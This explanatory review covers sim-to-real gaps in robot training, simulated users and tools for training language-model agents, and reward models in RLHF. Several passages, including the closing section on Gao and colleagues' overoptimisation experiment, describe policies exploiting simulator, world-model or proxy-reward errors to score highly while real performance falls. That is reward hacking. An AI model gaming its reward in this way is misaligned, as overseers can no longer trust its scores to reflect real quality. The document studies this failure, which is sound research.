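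Calibrating a simulator can't make up for a mechanism it leaves out, such as the bending of a robot's limbs. The two-step method in chemical plants has the same limit. Engineers can train a network on the errors that remain after calibration and add its corrections to the simulator's predictions.

The other standard remedy is domain randomisation. Instead of one best estimate of the physical parameters $\xi$, the programmer chooses a distribution $p$ and draws new values for each simulated episode. Training looks for the policy with the best average,

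$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p}\left[J(\pi;\hat T_\xi,\hat R)\right].$$

Suppose a fast gait earns a reward of 10 when the friction coefficient is at least 0.5 and 0 when it is lower, because the robot falls. A careful gait always earns 7. Training in a simulator with friction fixed at 0.8 favours the fast gait. If the simulator instead varies friction uniformly between 0.2 and 1, the fast gait averages 6.25, so training favours the careful one. Compared with the fast gait, the careful gait earns 7 more on a real floor with a coefficient of 0.4, but 3 less on a floor with a coefficient of 0.8.

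Some policies avoid this sacrifice by estimating the conditions from the robot's recent movements. A robot with such a policy could walk fast on a floor with good grip and carefully on a slippery one. Randomisation needs no real trials, unlike the transferability approach, but it covers only the properties that somebody thought to vary.

A policy's score in simulation may not show whether the simulations were randomised enough. *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala and colleagues, 2026) compared two policies for a four-legged robot, one trained in 128 parallel randomised simulations and the other in 8,192. They did about equally well in simulation, but on the real robot the policy trained in 128 simulations was less stable and earned much less reward.

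### Where simulation alone is enough

With these remedies, people can now train legged robots entirely in simulation. The survey by Aljalbout and colleagues describes four-legged robots that cross difficult terrain and two-legged robots trained the same way. Seo and colleagues similarly trained humanoids in fifteen minutes. Racing drones trained in simulation have beaten human champions.

The sim-to-online experiments by As and colleagues give indirect evidence of how well training in simulation works. The researchers wanted to study further training on real robots, but their four-legged robot could already walk stably after training only in simulation. So they limited the speeds it practised in simulation, to leave room for improvement during real training. The robot arm and model race car needed no such restriction, because the policies trained in simulation already fell short on the real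 hardware.

Walking has been a success even though feet slip and strike the ground. A walking robot usually touches its surroundings only with its feet, can manage largely with readings from its own joints and balance sensors, and can often correct a bad step with the next one. A robot that picks up a bottle has to recognise it through a camera and grip it in the right place, and may not get a second chance if the bottle falls over.

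### A game with exact rules and an imperfect camera

Differences in sensing and timing can ruin a policy even if the simulator's physics is exact. *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Zhou, Tavallaie and colleagues, 2026) presents a cheap test for embedded systems, in which a computer controls equipment through sensors and actuators. The task is the Atari game Breakout, where the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball at a wall of bricks. In simulation, the agent receives exact images and the game waits for each decision. In the real set-up, a camera watches the game on another computer's screen, an electronic device sends key presses that last 116 milliseconds, and the game keeps running while the agent decides.

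They also built an intermediate version that uses the camera but still has the game wait for the agent. They trained one agent in each version, using the same algorithm for ten million steps, and tested each agent over 100 games. On their scale, random play scores 0 and an average human scores 1.

| Training environment | Training time (days) | Score where trained | Score on the full real set-up |
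|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | 0.3 | 11.6 | 0.02 |
| Camera, game waits | 8.2 | 0.65 | not reported |
| Full real set-up | 19.1 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

The simulator-trained agent also scored only 0.01 in the intermediate version, so the camera alone was enough to make it fail. The camera's pictures were slightly darker, blurred and distorted, but a person could still play from them.

Both environments ran the same game, with the same rules and ball movement. Zhou and colleagues used none of the usual remedies, such as varying the brightness, position and sharpness of the simulated pictures, which might have helped more of the skill carry over. The experiment shows how large the gap can be without these remedies, in one game and with one agent per environment.

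Training in the real environment didn't make the agents robust either. Shifting the camera image by five pixels reduced the scores of both agents trained with the camera to 0.02. As with Thompson's circuit, the training had not penalised dependence on conditions that never changed.

### Why training can get worse on the real robot

Training a policy in simulation and then continuing on the hardware can make it worse. In more than 100 training runs on real robots, As and colleagues investigated why. Their three robots were an arm that had to find and lift a cube using camera images, a four-legged robot that followed joystick commands, and a fast model car that had to park at a given spot. The policies from simulation partly worked. The arm reached the cube but often failed to grasp it, and the car tended to overshoot.

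The training algorithm uses a second network, called a critic, to estimate the total reward that will follow each action, and adjusts the policy towards actions with high estimates. After training in simulation, these estimates are right for the simulator. On the real robot, the same action in the same state may lead to less reward, so the critic's estimates for some actions are too high. The policy shifts towards those actions and takes the robot into states for which the critic has little data. The estimates there are even less reliable, so the next update can make the policy even worse.

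The critic is itself a model, so training on a real robot can still optimise against a model's errors. In one test, researchers slightly changed the dynamics of a simulated car and continued training with the standard algorithm. The critic developed widespread overestimates as the car's performance fell.

Their main remedy is to let the critic catch up before changing the policy. Let $e$ be the critic's error before an update, and suppose each critic update leaves at most a share $q<1$ of it. If the policy changes only after $M$ critic updates, the error in the policy's update is at most

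$$\beta\,c\,q^M\lVert e\rVert,$$

where $\beta$ is the policy's learning rate and $c$ measures how strongly the critic affects the update. If $q=0.9$, one critic update leaves 90% of the error and twenty leave 12%. The formula holds only for small errors, but it suggests using a larger $M$ and a smaller $\beta$.

On the real robots, As and colleagues updated the policy once for every 20 critic updates and lowered the policy's learning rate. All three robots improved with these changes, but none improved when the team updated the policy and critic together at the same rate, even with the extra data described next.

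Running the simulation-trained policy on the robot for a while before changing anything gave the critic real data on what the policy does. This prevented a drop in performance for the four-legged robot and the car, but the arm learned well without it. Reusing data from earlier runs helped on all three robots. In the main test, those were real runs, so part of the benefit may have come simply from having more real experience. With the full method, the arm succeeded almost every time after about ten minutes, including resets. People still had to do the resets and watch for danger.

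### Twenty real attempts and a world model

A humanoid that carries objects around a room is a harder case, since a fall can damage the robot. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *WEVO*, looked for the best use of a small number of real attempts. Their robot, a Unitree G1, had three tasks:

- walk to a table, pick up a bottle and stand it in a box;
- pick up a bottle, step back, turn, squat and put it in a basket on the floor;
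- lift a basket with both hands and carry it to a table.

The policy takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs whole-body movements. For each task, Chen and colleagues reconstructed the room and objects in a photorealistic simulator and trained a starting policy to imitate 200 simulated demonstrations. They then ran this policy on the real robot until they had recorded ten successes and ten failures. The policy failed more often than it succeeded, so they sometimes needed more than 20 attempts and discarded the surplus failures.

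In one arm of the experiment, reinforcement learning improved the policy directly from the 20 recordings. In another, the recordings helped to train a world model that predicts what the robot's camera will see, and the policy then practised in that model. There were 15 rounds of 32 rollouts, 480 in all, and each round used the latest version of the policy. A third arm ran the same learning algorithm in the simulator. The table gives success rates over 20 real trials per task.

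| Training after imitation | Bottle in box | Bottle in floor basket | Carry basket | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 20% | 10% | 23.3% |
| In the simulator | 30% | 0% | 0% | 10.0% |
| On 20 real recordings | 60% | 45% | 40% | 48.3% |
| On 480 world-model rollouts, generated once | 70% | 55% | 50% | 58.3% |
| On 480 world-model rollouts, new ones each round | 85% | 75% | 65% | 75.0% |

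This doesn't show that a world model beats the same number of real trials. In the real-data arm, the robot collected no new trials as its policy changed. The fairest comparison is with the fourth row, where the policy also learned from a fixed set of attempts by the starting policy, but from 480 instead of 20. That raised the mean by ten points, or six successes in 60 trials, which could easily be chance. Generating new rollouts with the current policy added nearly 17 points. Much of the world model's advantage may therefore come from training the policy on the results of its own changes, which further real trials would also allow.

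The world model did not obviously save time either. At the full minute allowed for each, the 480 rollouts would add up to eight hours of movement. Practice in the world model took about 12 hours on eight data-centre graphics cards, after 17 hours of preparing the model for each task. The team did avoid the work of resetting the room hundreds of times and the risk of breaking the robot.

The world model also drew on much more than 20 recordings. It started from a video model that others had trained on footage of people and recordings of the same type of robot. Chen and colleagues added the 200 simulated demonstrations and 11 hours of simulated play, in which the robot walked around and grasped, dropped and bumped into things. Leaving out the play lowered mean success from 75% to 63.3%. During practice, a physics simulator still calculated how the robot's body moved, and the world model supplied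 only the camera view, including what happened to the objects.

This division of labour may help explain why rollouts of up to a minute were useful. At ten pictures a second, a minute is 600 predicted pictures, far longer than one could expect a video model to stay accurate. But the robot's own movements couldn't drift as the pictures could, and every rollout began from a real picture.

Success also depended on how the policy learned from the world model. A separate network scored the robot's progress throughout each rollout. When the team instead rewarded only completed tasks, mean success was 45%. Two earlier methods for using world models reached 33.3% and 40% under the team's conditions. All three results are below the 48.3% achieved by learning directly from the real recordings.

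### Why the simulator did harm

The simulator had produced a reasonable starting policy, but further training in it with reinforcement learning reduced success on all three tasks. Unlike the earlier imitation of demonstrations, reinforcement learning searches for behaviour that scores well in the simulator, and Chen and colleagues think it exploited differences between the simulated and real images. Clear evidence would be simulator scores that rose while real performance fell, but they don't report this for these policies. Another possibility is that the training algorithm failed.

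They do have evidence that the simulator was bad at evaluating policies. While training the policy in the world model, they tested successive versions of it there, in the simulator and on the real robot. Success in the world model and on the robot rose together. In the simulator, success stayed almost level for the two bottle tasks and fell substantially for the basket task. The simulator therefore ranked later basket policies below earlier ones even though the later ones were better in reality (a value inversion), so anyone using it to choose among them would have kept a worse policy.

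Aljalbout and colleagues recommend testing a simulator by running several policies both in simulation and on the robot, then calculating the correlation between the two sets of scores. A simulator can produce policies that do well on average even when this correlation is low, but it is then little help in deciding what to change next. The policies tested need to resemble those the search will reach, because a simulator may rank early policies correctly and later ones incorrectly.

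### A world model that didn't know the test tasks

Sharma, Sun and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison with a small robot arm in *World-Gymnast*. They started with a policy trained on demonstrations and continued training it either in a simulator or in a video world model, where a vision-language model judged whether each predicted video showed success. They then tested the policies on a real robot, with 50 trials per task.

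| Task | Demonstrations only | Then simulator | Then world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 40% | 34% | 58% |
| Close a drawer | 62% | 74% | 62% |
| Put an aubergine in a sink | 4% | 32% | 72% |
| Put an aubergine in a basket | 8% | 40% | 78% |

Here the simulator helped on three of the four tasks and did better than the world model at closing the drawer. The world model did better on the other three tasks, even though it wasn't trained on the test tasks and the simulator had copies of the test scenes.

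The two arms also used different rewards. The starting policy rarely completed a task in the simulator, so a reward for completion alone gave it almost nothing to learn from, and Sharma and colleagues gave partial credit there. The simulator had also been designed to evaluate policies rather than train them. These choices, rather than the accuracy of either environment, may explain part of the difference in results.

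Real data could improve the world model further. After the team added about 100 real recordings for each task, a policy trained in the updated model closed the drawer in 95% of real trials. Training on predicted videos that started from a picture of the test scene achieved 100% without new real trials, but generally made the policy worse at the other tasks. The team also warns that the model becomes unreliable when the first picture is too unlike its training data, that the judge makes mistakes, and that a policy may exploit unrealistic physics in the model.

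The team reports that training on more varied tasks further raised success from 74% to 81%, but they measured this in the same world model they used for training. A policy that had learned to exploit the model would also have scored well there, so these gains are weaker evidence than the results of the real trials.

### Rebuilt simulations against further real training

Results for simulators look very different in Gu and colleagues' experiments. They gave a language-model agent videos of a real scene and had it build a simulated copy. The agent wrote programs to model the objects, compared the rendered images with the real ones, tested how the objects moved and corrected errors.

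Each of the five tasks had a starting policy trained on 60 real demonstrations. A second network then learned to make small corrections to that policy's movements. Four versions of this network trained with the same method and equal amounts of data: one on the real robot, one in the agent's simulation, and two in simulations built with other groups' tools. The table shows success over 30 real trials per task.

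| Task | Start | Real robot | Agent's simulation | PolaRiS | SimFoundry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a peg | 66.7% | 86.7% | 100% | 83.3% | 73.3% |
| Stack cups | 53.3% | 96.7% | 100% | 66.7% | 83.3% |
| Insert a gear | 43.3% | 86.7% | 93.3% | 60% | 40% |
| Take out a tissue and wipe | 46.7% | 60% | 70% | 50% | 46.7% |
| Tighten a bottle cap | 53.3% | 93.3% | 93.3% | 63.3% | 56.7% |

Training in the agent's simulation matched or beat real training on every task. Over all five tasks, it produced 137 successes out of 150, compared with 127 for real training, but the difference is too small to be sure that simulation was better. Even equal performance from the same amount of data would favour simulation, because simulated attempts don't need a robot or someone to put the objects back.

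Training in simulation did better than training in the real environment, and Gu and colleagues suggest this is because the simulation put the objects in more varied positions for the same amount of data. Real training with more varied positions might close the gap, but it would take more work between attempts.

The two rival simulators improved the starting policy much less. SimFoundry rebuilt the gears without teeth and got the shaft spacing wrong, so a policy could perform perfectly in it without learning anything about how to mesh real gears. As with the learned models that Lambert and colleagues tested, getting such details right matters more than general accuracy.

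### What the comparisons held equal

The robot studies differ in what they controlled for, and so in what their results can settle.

| Study | What the compared policies shared | Real trials per policy and task |
|---|---|---|
| WEVO | Starting policy; the real-data arm and the world model also shared 20 recordings | 20 |
| World-Gymnast | Starting policy | 50 |
| Real2Worlds2Real | Starting policy, learning method and amount of training data | 30 |

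Only Gu and colleagues gave training in the real environment as much data as the methods they compared it with. Chen and colleagues studied what to do when real data is scarce, which is the more common problem with humanoids. Sharma and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning in the real environment, so their experiment compares two models with each other.

If a policy's true success rate is 50%, the measured rate has a standard error of 11 percentage points with 20 trials, 9 with 30 and 7 with 50. The difference between 75% and 48.3% in WEVO, which combines 60 trials on each side, is about three standard errors. However, these figures account only for chance variation in the test trials. Each WEVO result comes from a single training run, and another run of the same method could have produced a better or worse policy. Testing one policy more times doesn't measure that variation, so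 As and colleagues repeated each of their settings three times.

Who built each environment also matters. The WEVO team included two people who had helped to build its simulator, so they presumably knew how to use it well. But in all three studies, the environment that the team was proposing had the best average result. Chen's and Sharma's teams each proposed a world model, and Gu's proposed a simulator. Each team had probably spent the most effort on its own method. No study had outside experts set up the competing environments, and none tested a world model and an agent-built simulation on the same task.

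## Language-model agents trained with simulated users and simulated tools

An AI assistant's environment is mainly its user and the tools it can call, such as a search engine or a booking system. The user's response to each reply determines the situation the assistant faces next, so Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, treat the user as the environment's transition function, the $T$ of the earlier formalism. The user also judges whether a reply was good, so a simulated user can be wrong about both the dynamics and the reward.

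Reinforcement learning can take thousands of conversations, and few people would sit through them with an assistant that is still learning. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) also mentions safety, privacy and the difficulty of repeating a failed attempt under the same conditions. Some companies train on live users, as Cursor does with its code editor, but the usual substitute is a language model that plays the user. Another language model often imitates the tools. *CM2* (2026) calls this the dominant approach to training agents that use tools, because real online services take a lot of work to maintain.

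Computers are generally easier to imitate than people. A computer's response follows from its code and its current state, so a developer can check a simulated response by running the same command on a real machine. Two people with the same aim will word it differently, leave out different details and lose patience at different points. Nobody can return a person to an earlier state of mind to see how they would have answered a different reply. Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) point out in *MIMESIS* that developers train the language models that play users to be helpful and explicit, whereas real users can be vague, impatient or uncooperative.

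### Customers who make the job too easy

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured how much simulated users differ from people. It used τ-bench, a set of test tasks in which an agent handles requests from customers of an airline and an online shop. A language model normally plays the customer. Zhou and colleagues had 451 people play the customer in 165 of these tasks, and compared these people with 31 language models that played the same customers with the same agent.

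About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of those from GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people, and expressed uncertainty twice as often. Simulated customers tended to give names, email addresses and order numbers at the start, while people gave details gradually. People were more likely to make accusations, and some simulated customers were more likely to suggest another approach.

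Zhou and colleagues combined behaviour, task outcomes and ratings of the agent in an index from 0 to 100 that measures how closely simulated customers match people. The best simulated customer scored 76, while one group of people compared with another scored 92.7. Outside OpenAI's GPT series, more capable language models didn't reliably behave more like people. When the team prompted one language model with a description of how people behave, some of its behaviour became more realistic, but its score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a sample of 50 tasks.

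The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. Testing it only with the easiest simulated customers would have hidden about two fifths of its failures. Phan and colleagues report a larger gap for a newer agent, which completed 82% to 84% of tasks when leading language models played the customer. But their figure for people, 63.6%, is the same as the one Zhou and colleagues measured with the older agent, so part of that gap may come from the change of agent.

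When the simulated customer was one of four language models fine-tuned for role-play or to behave like people, the agent did worse than it did with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to those models' trouble following the task instructions. A success rate close to the rate with people is therefore weak evidence that a simulated customer is realistic, because one that is too cooperative but bad at explaining the task could also produce it.

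The benchmark's automatic reward was unreliable too. It checks whether the shop's or airline's database ends up in the expected state. People judged that 71% of the conversations that earned no reward had succeeded, and that a third of those that earned the full reward had failed or only partly succeeded. Customers can't see the database, so they may have been wrong in some of these cases.

The human side of this comparison was partly artificial, because participants acted out written instructions in a sandbox (an isolated test system) and had no flight or money of their own at stake. Real customers might be even less patient.

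*Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compared simulated users with 146 people who used assistants to plan trips, meals, gifts and ways to learn a skill. The people more often worked through a plan step by step, while simulated users, except when choosing gifts, more often asked for a complete plan at once. An assistant trained with simulated users would get less practice at helping someone who is still working out what they want.

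### The same assistant trained with different users

To find out whether such differences affect training, Suh and colleagues trained copies of one small assistant with different simulated users and kept everything else the same. All the simulated users in the main comparison were built from one 14-billion-parameter language model. In the simplest version, a prompt told the model to role-play a person with a particular aim, such as making a text more concise. Another version began each conversation with a real user's first message, and a third gave the user a trait such as impatience. For the last version, they fine-tuned the model on the users' side of WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, so that it learned to write what users tend to write next.

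The team then recruited 283 people to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement. At each turn, a participant saw replies from two unnamed assistants side by side, chose one and continued from it. Each conversation lasted at least five turns, and at least 90 people compared each pair of assistants. The team also used WildBench, a benchmark of 1,024 tasks from real conversations, with a checklist for judging the reply to each task. The table shows how often each trained assistant beat the untrained one.

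| Simulated user in training | Wins over untrained assistant, WildBench | Wins over untrained assistant, people |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| Role-play with a real first message | 59.9% | not tested |
| Role-play with a personality | 61.3% | not tested |
| Fine-tuned on real users' messages | 68.4% | 58.1% |

People had no clear preference between the untrained assistant and the one trained with the simplest role-play, whose win rate had a 95% confidence interval of 46.5% to 54.9%. They modestly preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user to the untrained one (54.3% to 61.8%), and chose it in 57.3% of comparisons with the role-play-trained one. Some participants found it more personal and attentive to context, while others found its replies too long or too literary.

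More realistic role-play also helped on WildBench, but the team tested only the simplest version with people. Unlike the human study, the benchmark may slightly favour the fine-tuned user, because its tasks and the fine-tuning data come from different conversations in the same collection.

The training reward still came from two language models, which read each finished conversation along with the user's hidden aim and scored it from 0 to 10. The experiment therefore changed the dynamics but kept the same imperfect reward. Because an assistant can learn to score well with particular judges, the team used three different language models to judge the WildBench replies.

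### Testing with unfamiliar simulated users

Suh and colleagues also tested each assistant with simulated users it hadn't trained with. One of these, fine-tuned on later conversations, was not used to train any assistant. The table gives the judges' average marks, converted to a scale of 0 to 100.

| Simulated user in the test | Untrained | Trained with simplest role-play | Trained with fine-tuned user |
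|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest role-play | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Fine-tuned user from training | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Fine-tuned user new to all assistants | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

The two trained assistants looked equally good with the role-played user but were almost ten points apart with either fine-tuned user. The role-played user hid a difference that people noticed, though it did not cause a value inversion between the assistants. In a similar comparison with the second role-play version, the gap grew as conversations got longer with the fine-tuned user but stayed roughly level with the role-played one.

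Unfamiliar simulated users can therefore reveal some overfitting to the training user. However, even with the new fine-tuned user, the role-play-trained assistant scored 12 points higher than the untrained one, while people saw no clear improvement. The tasks were different, so the two results don't directly contradict each other, but they suggest that a better simulated user can still overstate progress.

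Using a larger, newer language model to role-play the user didn't significantly improve the assistants. With fine-tuned users, going from 7 to 14 billion parameters made little difference, but going to 32 billion raised the assistant's win rate over the untrained assistant from 68.4% to 75%. Suh and colleagues suggest that a stronger model sounds more fluent but doesn't act more like a human user, whereas fine-tuning lets it learn from real behaviour.

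The advantage of the fine-tuned user over the simplest role-play was largest in creative writing, at 12.9 percentage points on the WildBench checklists. The difference wasn't significant in maths or coding, where tasks usually have a correct answer and success depends more on solving the problem than on following what the user wants over several messages. Training with the fine-tuned user also didn't significantly improve numerical accuracy or code correctness compared with the untrained assistant.

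None of these assistants trained with live people, so the experiment compares only models of the user. It shows that real data made one of them much more useful, as 20 real recordings did for the world model in WEVO. That data also becomes outdated. WildChat's users were talking to versions of ChatGPT from 2023 and 2024, and people may respond differently to an assistant that behaves differently.

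### Other results with role-played users

Training with a role-playing language model can still produce an assistant that helps real users. *CollabLLM* (2025) trained a larger assistant this way and tested it with 201 people, in a study whose format Suh and colleagues later followed. About 57% of participants rated the document they produced very good, compared with 39% for the assistant without this training, and they spent 10.4% less time on the task.

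The reward may explain much of the difference. *CollabLLM* scored each reply by continuing the conversation with the simulated user for a few turns and rating the result on measures such as the quality of the finished work and the amount of text the user had to read. This can reward a clarifying question that makes a later answer better. In a separate test, the trained assistant asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, compared with 16% for the untrained one. Even an unrealistic simulated user may be good enough to teach an assistant to ask clarifying questions.

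*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026) found a much smaller benefit from fine-tuning the simulated user, using a smaller assistant and smaller simulated users. Training raised the share of WildBench checklist items the assistant satisfied from 28.8% to 39.8% with a role-played user and to 40.6% with a fine-tuned one, when the same language model judged both. Most of the gain therefore came from training with a simulated user, whether or not that user was fine-tuned.

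The paper's best result, 41.4%, came from a fine-tuned simulated user that also rated each reply. This cut computation by more than half compared with using a separate judge. But the same language model supplied both the dynamics and the reward, so an error in how it modelled what users want could affect both.

Phan and colleagues fine-tuned a simulated user on human conversations and also trained it to show 13 difficult behaviours taken from real conversations, such as changing the requirements or refusing to clarify a request. Agents trained with it scored 29.5 on average across eight sets of tasks, compared with 26.1 for agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user. They did better with all nine simulated users they were tested with, none of which was used in training. The team didn't test the agents with people. Their simulated user was also more realistic as well as deliberately difficult,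 so it's unclear which of these helped.

### Imitated tools that trained better agents

Agents trained in simulated software have sometimes outperformed agents trained in the real software. In *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training*, Li, Inan and colleagues (2025) used OfficeBench, a benchmark of tasks with applications such as Word, Excel, calendars and email. They trained one agent in the benchmark's own software and another in a simulation, where o4-mini, an OpenAI language model, generated the response to each action from a description of the tools and an example. For both agents, the training tasks needed one application and the test tasks needed two or three.

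| Reinforcement learning | Two applications | Three applications |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 27.3% |
| In OfficeBench's software | 60.8% | 28.6% |
| In the imitation | 64.7% | 34.5% |

Li and colleagues think the difference came from the error messages. When an action failed, OfficeBench gave a short, fixed message. The imitation's message described the problem, for example that a meeting overlapped with a lunch break, so the agent could correct its mistake and earn the reward.

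This explanation is based on one published example. The study's percentages are consistent with a test of 51 two-application tasks and 55 three-application tasks, so the agent trained in simulation leads by only about two tasks in the first group and three in the second, which could be chance. In the simulation, o4-mini also decided whether the agent had succeeded, so the simulated and real environments may have differed in their rewards as well as their messages.

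The "real" environment here was a benchmark sandbox with no office workers or live accounts, so the study compares working software with a language model's simulation of it. *LLMs as Scalable, General-Purpose Simulators For Evolving Digital Agent Training* (2025) also used a sandbox, WebArena, whose websites are copies that researchers host for testing. An agent trained only on simulated interfaces did better on WebArena than one trained on data from those websites. In both studies, though, the final tests ran in the sandbox, which should have favoured the agents that had trained on it.

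### Search results from invented worlds

For *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen team trained world models on more than ten million records of agents interacting with terminals, phones, websites and other software. Given an agent's action, the models write what the software would return. In one experiment, an agent learned to search the web using either a live search engine or a world model in its place.

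The team created 1,000 fictional worlds for the world model to simulate instead of the existing web. Each had a database of several hundred consistent facts, such as a ranking of smartphones on sale in 2029. The facts were invented, so the agent couldn't answer from memory. The team also instructed the world model to leave complete answers out of its search results, so the agent had to open pages and combine what it found.

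The team tested the agents on WideSearch, a benchmark of 200 tasks that involve collecting facts from the real web. The agent's score for individual facts was 34 out of 100 before training. Over the first 60 steps, it reached 50.3 when trained with the fictional worlds and 45.6 when trained with the live search engine.

Both agents learned to make fewer searches. The one trained in fictional worlds went from opening 2.5 pages per task to 4, while the other dropped to 1.5. Real search results often contained enough information to answer the training questions, so the agent trained with them had little reason to open pages. Opening pages is probably more useful on WideSearch, which asks for whole tables of facts.

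The live search engine can't answer questions about invented smartphones, so the two agents must have trained on different questions. Part of the difference may come from the questions rather than the search results. The comparison also stops after 60 steps, so it doesn't show whether the agent trained on live search would have caught up.

Search was also the software that the world models imitated worst. When judges compared predicted responses with real ones, the larger world model scored 37.8 out of 100 for search and 68.5 for software engineering. The web changes constantly and no language model can remember all of it, so search is one computer system that is nearly as hard to predict as a person. The fictional worlds avoided this problem because they had no real search results to match.

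### A faithful environment and a good teacher

A training environment is faithful if its sim-to-real gap is small, so that $J(\pi;\hat T,\hat R)$ is close to $J(\pi;T,R)$. It is effective if the policy $\hat\pi$ trained in it has a high $J(\hat\pi;T,R)$. Phan and colleagues likewise recommend measuring a simulated user's realism separately from how well the agents trained with it perform elsewhere. An environment can be effective without being faithful. For example, a flight simulator is useful because engines fail in it far more often than in real aircraft.

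Language models make such changes easy. They can explain errors that real software reports with a code, and produce rare failures on demand. *GenEnv* (2025) uses a language model to write new tasks suited to the agent's recent performance, so that the tasks stay challenging but possible. Developers can make similar changes to real software, for example by rewriting OfficeBench's error messages. Neither Li and colleagues nor the Qwen team tested an improved version of the real environment, so their results don't show that a language model had to replace it.

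The simulator's accuracy still matters. The Qwen team trained agents for OpenClaw, a platform for general-purpose AI agents, using two language models to simulate its environments. When the simulator was a language model with no special training for the task, the agents' scores rose only from 65.4 to 66.7 on one benchmark and did not improve on another. When it was the team's world model, scores rose to 69.7 on the first benchmark and from 47.9 to 55 on the second.

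In another experiment, training with simulated tools didn't help on one benchmark and helped only slightly on another until the team gave the world model instructions for each task. Scores then rose from 32.4 to 36.1 and from 21.5 to 33.8. The instructions added difficulties such as temporary failures and incomplete results, but they also specified how the tools should respond and what counted as success. The improvement may therefore have come from harder training, more accurate tool responses or both.

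Whether an unrealistic environment does harm depends on what it gets wrong. If a simulated user gets annoyed by a question that most people would welcome, the agent learns the wrong action. Changing only how often a situation occurs is safer, provided the agent can recognise the situation. An agent that can see whether a user has left out a date can learn to ask for it only when necessary, even if simulated users leave it out far too often. An agent that can't see this will learn to ask too often, like the robot that walks carefully on every floor.

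The fictional search results may have had a milder version of this effect. They never contained a complete answer, so training never rewarded the agent for noticing when it could stop. It therefore learned to open more pages, which suited WideSearch but would waste time on simple questions.

An environment built for training also gives misleading test scores. Suppose 5% of real users leave out an important detail, and an agent succeeds with 40% of those users and 95% of the rest. Its true success rate is about 92%. Its measured rate would be about 68% in a simulation where half the users leave out the detail, and 95% in one where none do. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly with simulated users, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking stays the same.

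## Experiments on reward models as stand-ins for human judgement

A simulated user can keep a conversation going, but training also needs a score for each reply. People don't have time to judge every reply, so developers collect a limited number of human judgements, fit a reward model to them, and train the language model to get high scores from it. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

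### Learning a reward from choices

The judgements are usually comparisons. A person reads a prompt $x$ and two replies, and picks the better one. The reward model gives each reply $y$ a number $r(x,y)$, and the Bradley-Terry formula, published in 1952, turns two of these numbers into the probability that a person picks $y_1$ over $y_0$:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_0 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(r(x,y_0)-r(x,y_1)\right)}.$$

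When two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% probability of being chosen. A lead of one point raises a response's probability to 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to 88%. The reward model usually starts as a pretrained language model with a new last layer that outputs a single number. Training then adjusts the model to maximise the probability of the choices people made.

The formula uses only the difference between two rewards, as Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* Adding 5 to the reward of every reply to a prompt would not change any of the probabilities, so a reward of 3 means nothing on its own. People also often disagree about which reply is better. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) put typical agreement between annotators at 60% to 75% in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*.

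### Training against the reward model

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-$n$ selection, in which the language model writes $n$ replies and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. This leaves the language model unchanged. Reinforcement learning instead changes the language model, usually by maximising

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

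where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, $\pi$ is the policy in training, and $\lambda$ sets the size of a penalty for drifting away from the start. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures this drift:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right].$$

The divergence is zero if the two policies are identical. If the new policy never writes half of what the starting policy would have written, and is twice as likely to write each of the remaining replies, the divergence is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. The penalty exists because the reward model learned from replies like those of the starting policy, and its scores become less reliable as the new policy's replies become less like them.

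Best-of-$n$ selection also moves the replies away from the starting policy. The usual formula for this divergence is $\log n-(n-1)/n$, which is 1.4 for $n=10$ and 5.9 for $n=1000$.

### The gold reward model experiment

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how the quality of replies changes as optimisation against a reward model gets stronger. Human judges would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with six billion parameters instead. In each of 100,000 pairs of replies, the reply with the higher gold score was labelled as the better one. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with between three million and three billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked both the proxy score and the gold score.

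The gold score rose at first and later fell, even as the proxy's score kept rising. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fit the gain in gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ mostly determines how quickly the score rises at first, and $\beta$ how soon the proxy's errors cancel the gains. Gao and colleagues found the formulas by trying several rather than deriving them. However, they chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted the results up to $n=60{,}000$. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

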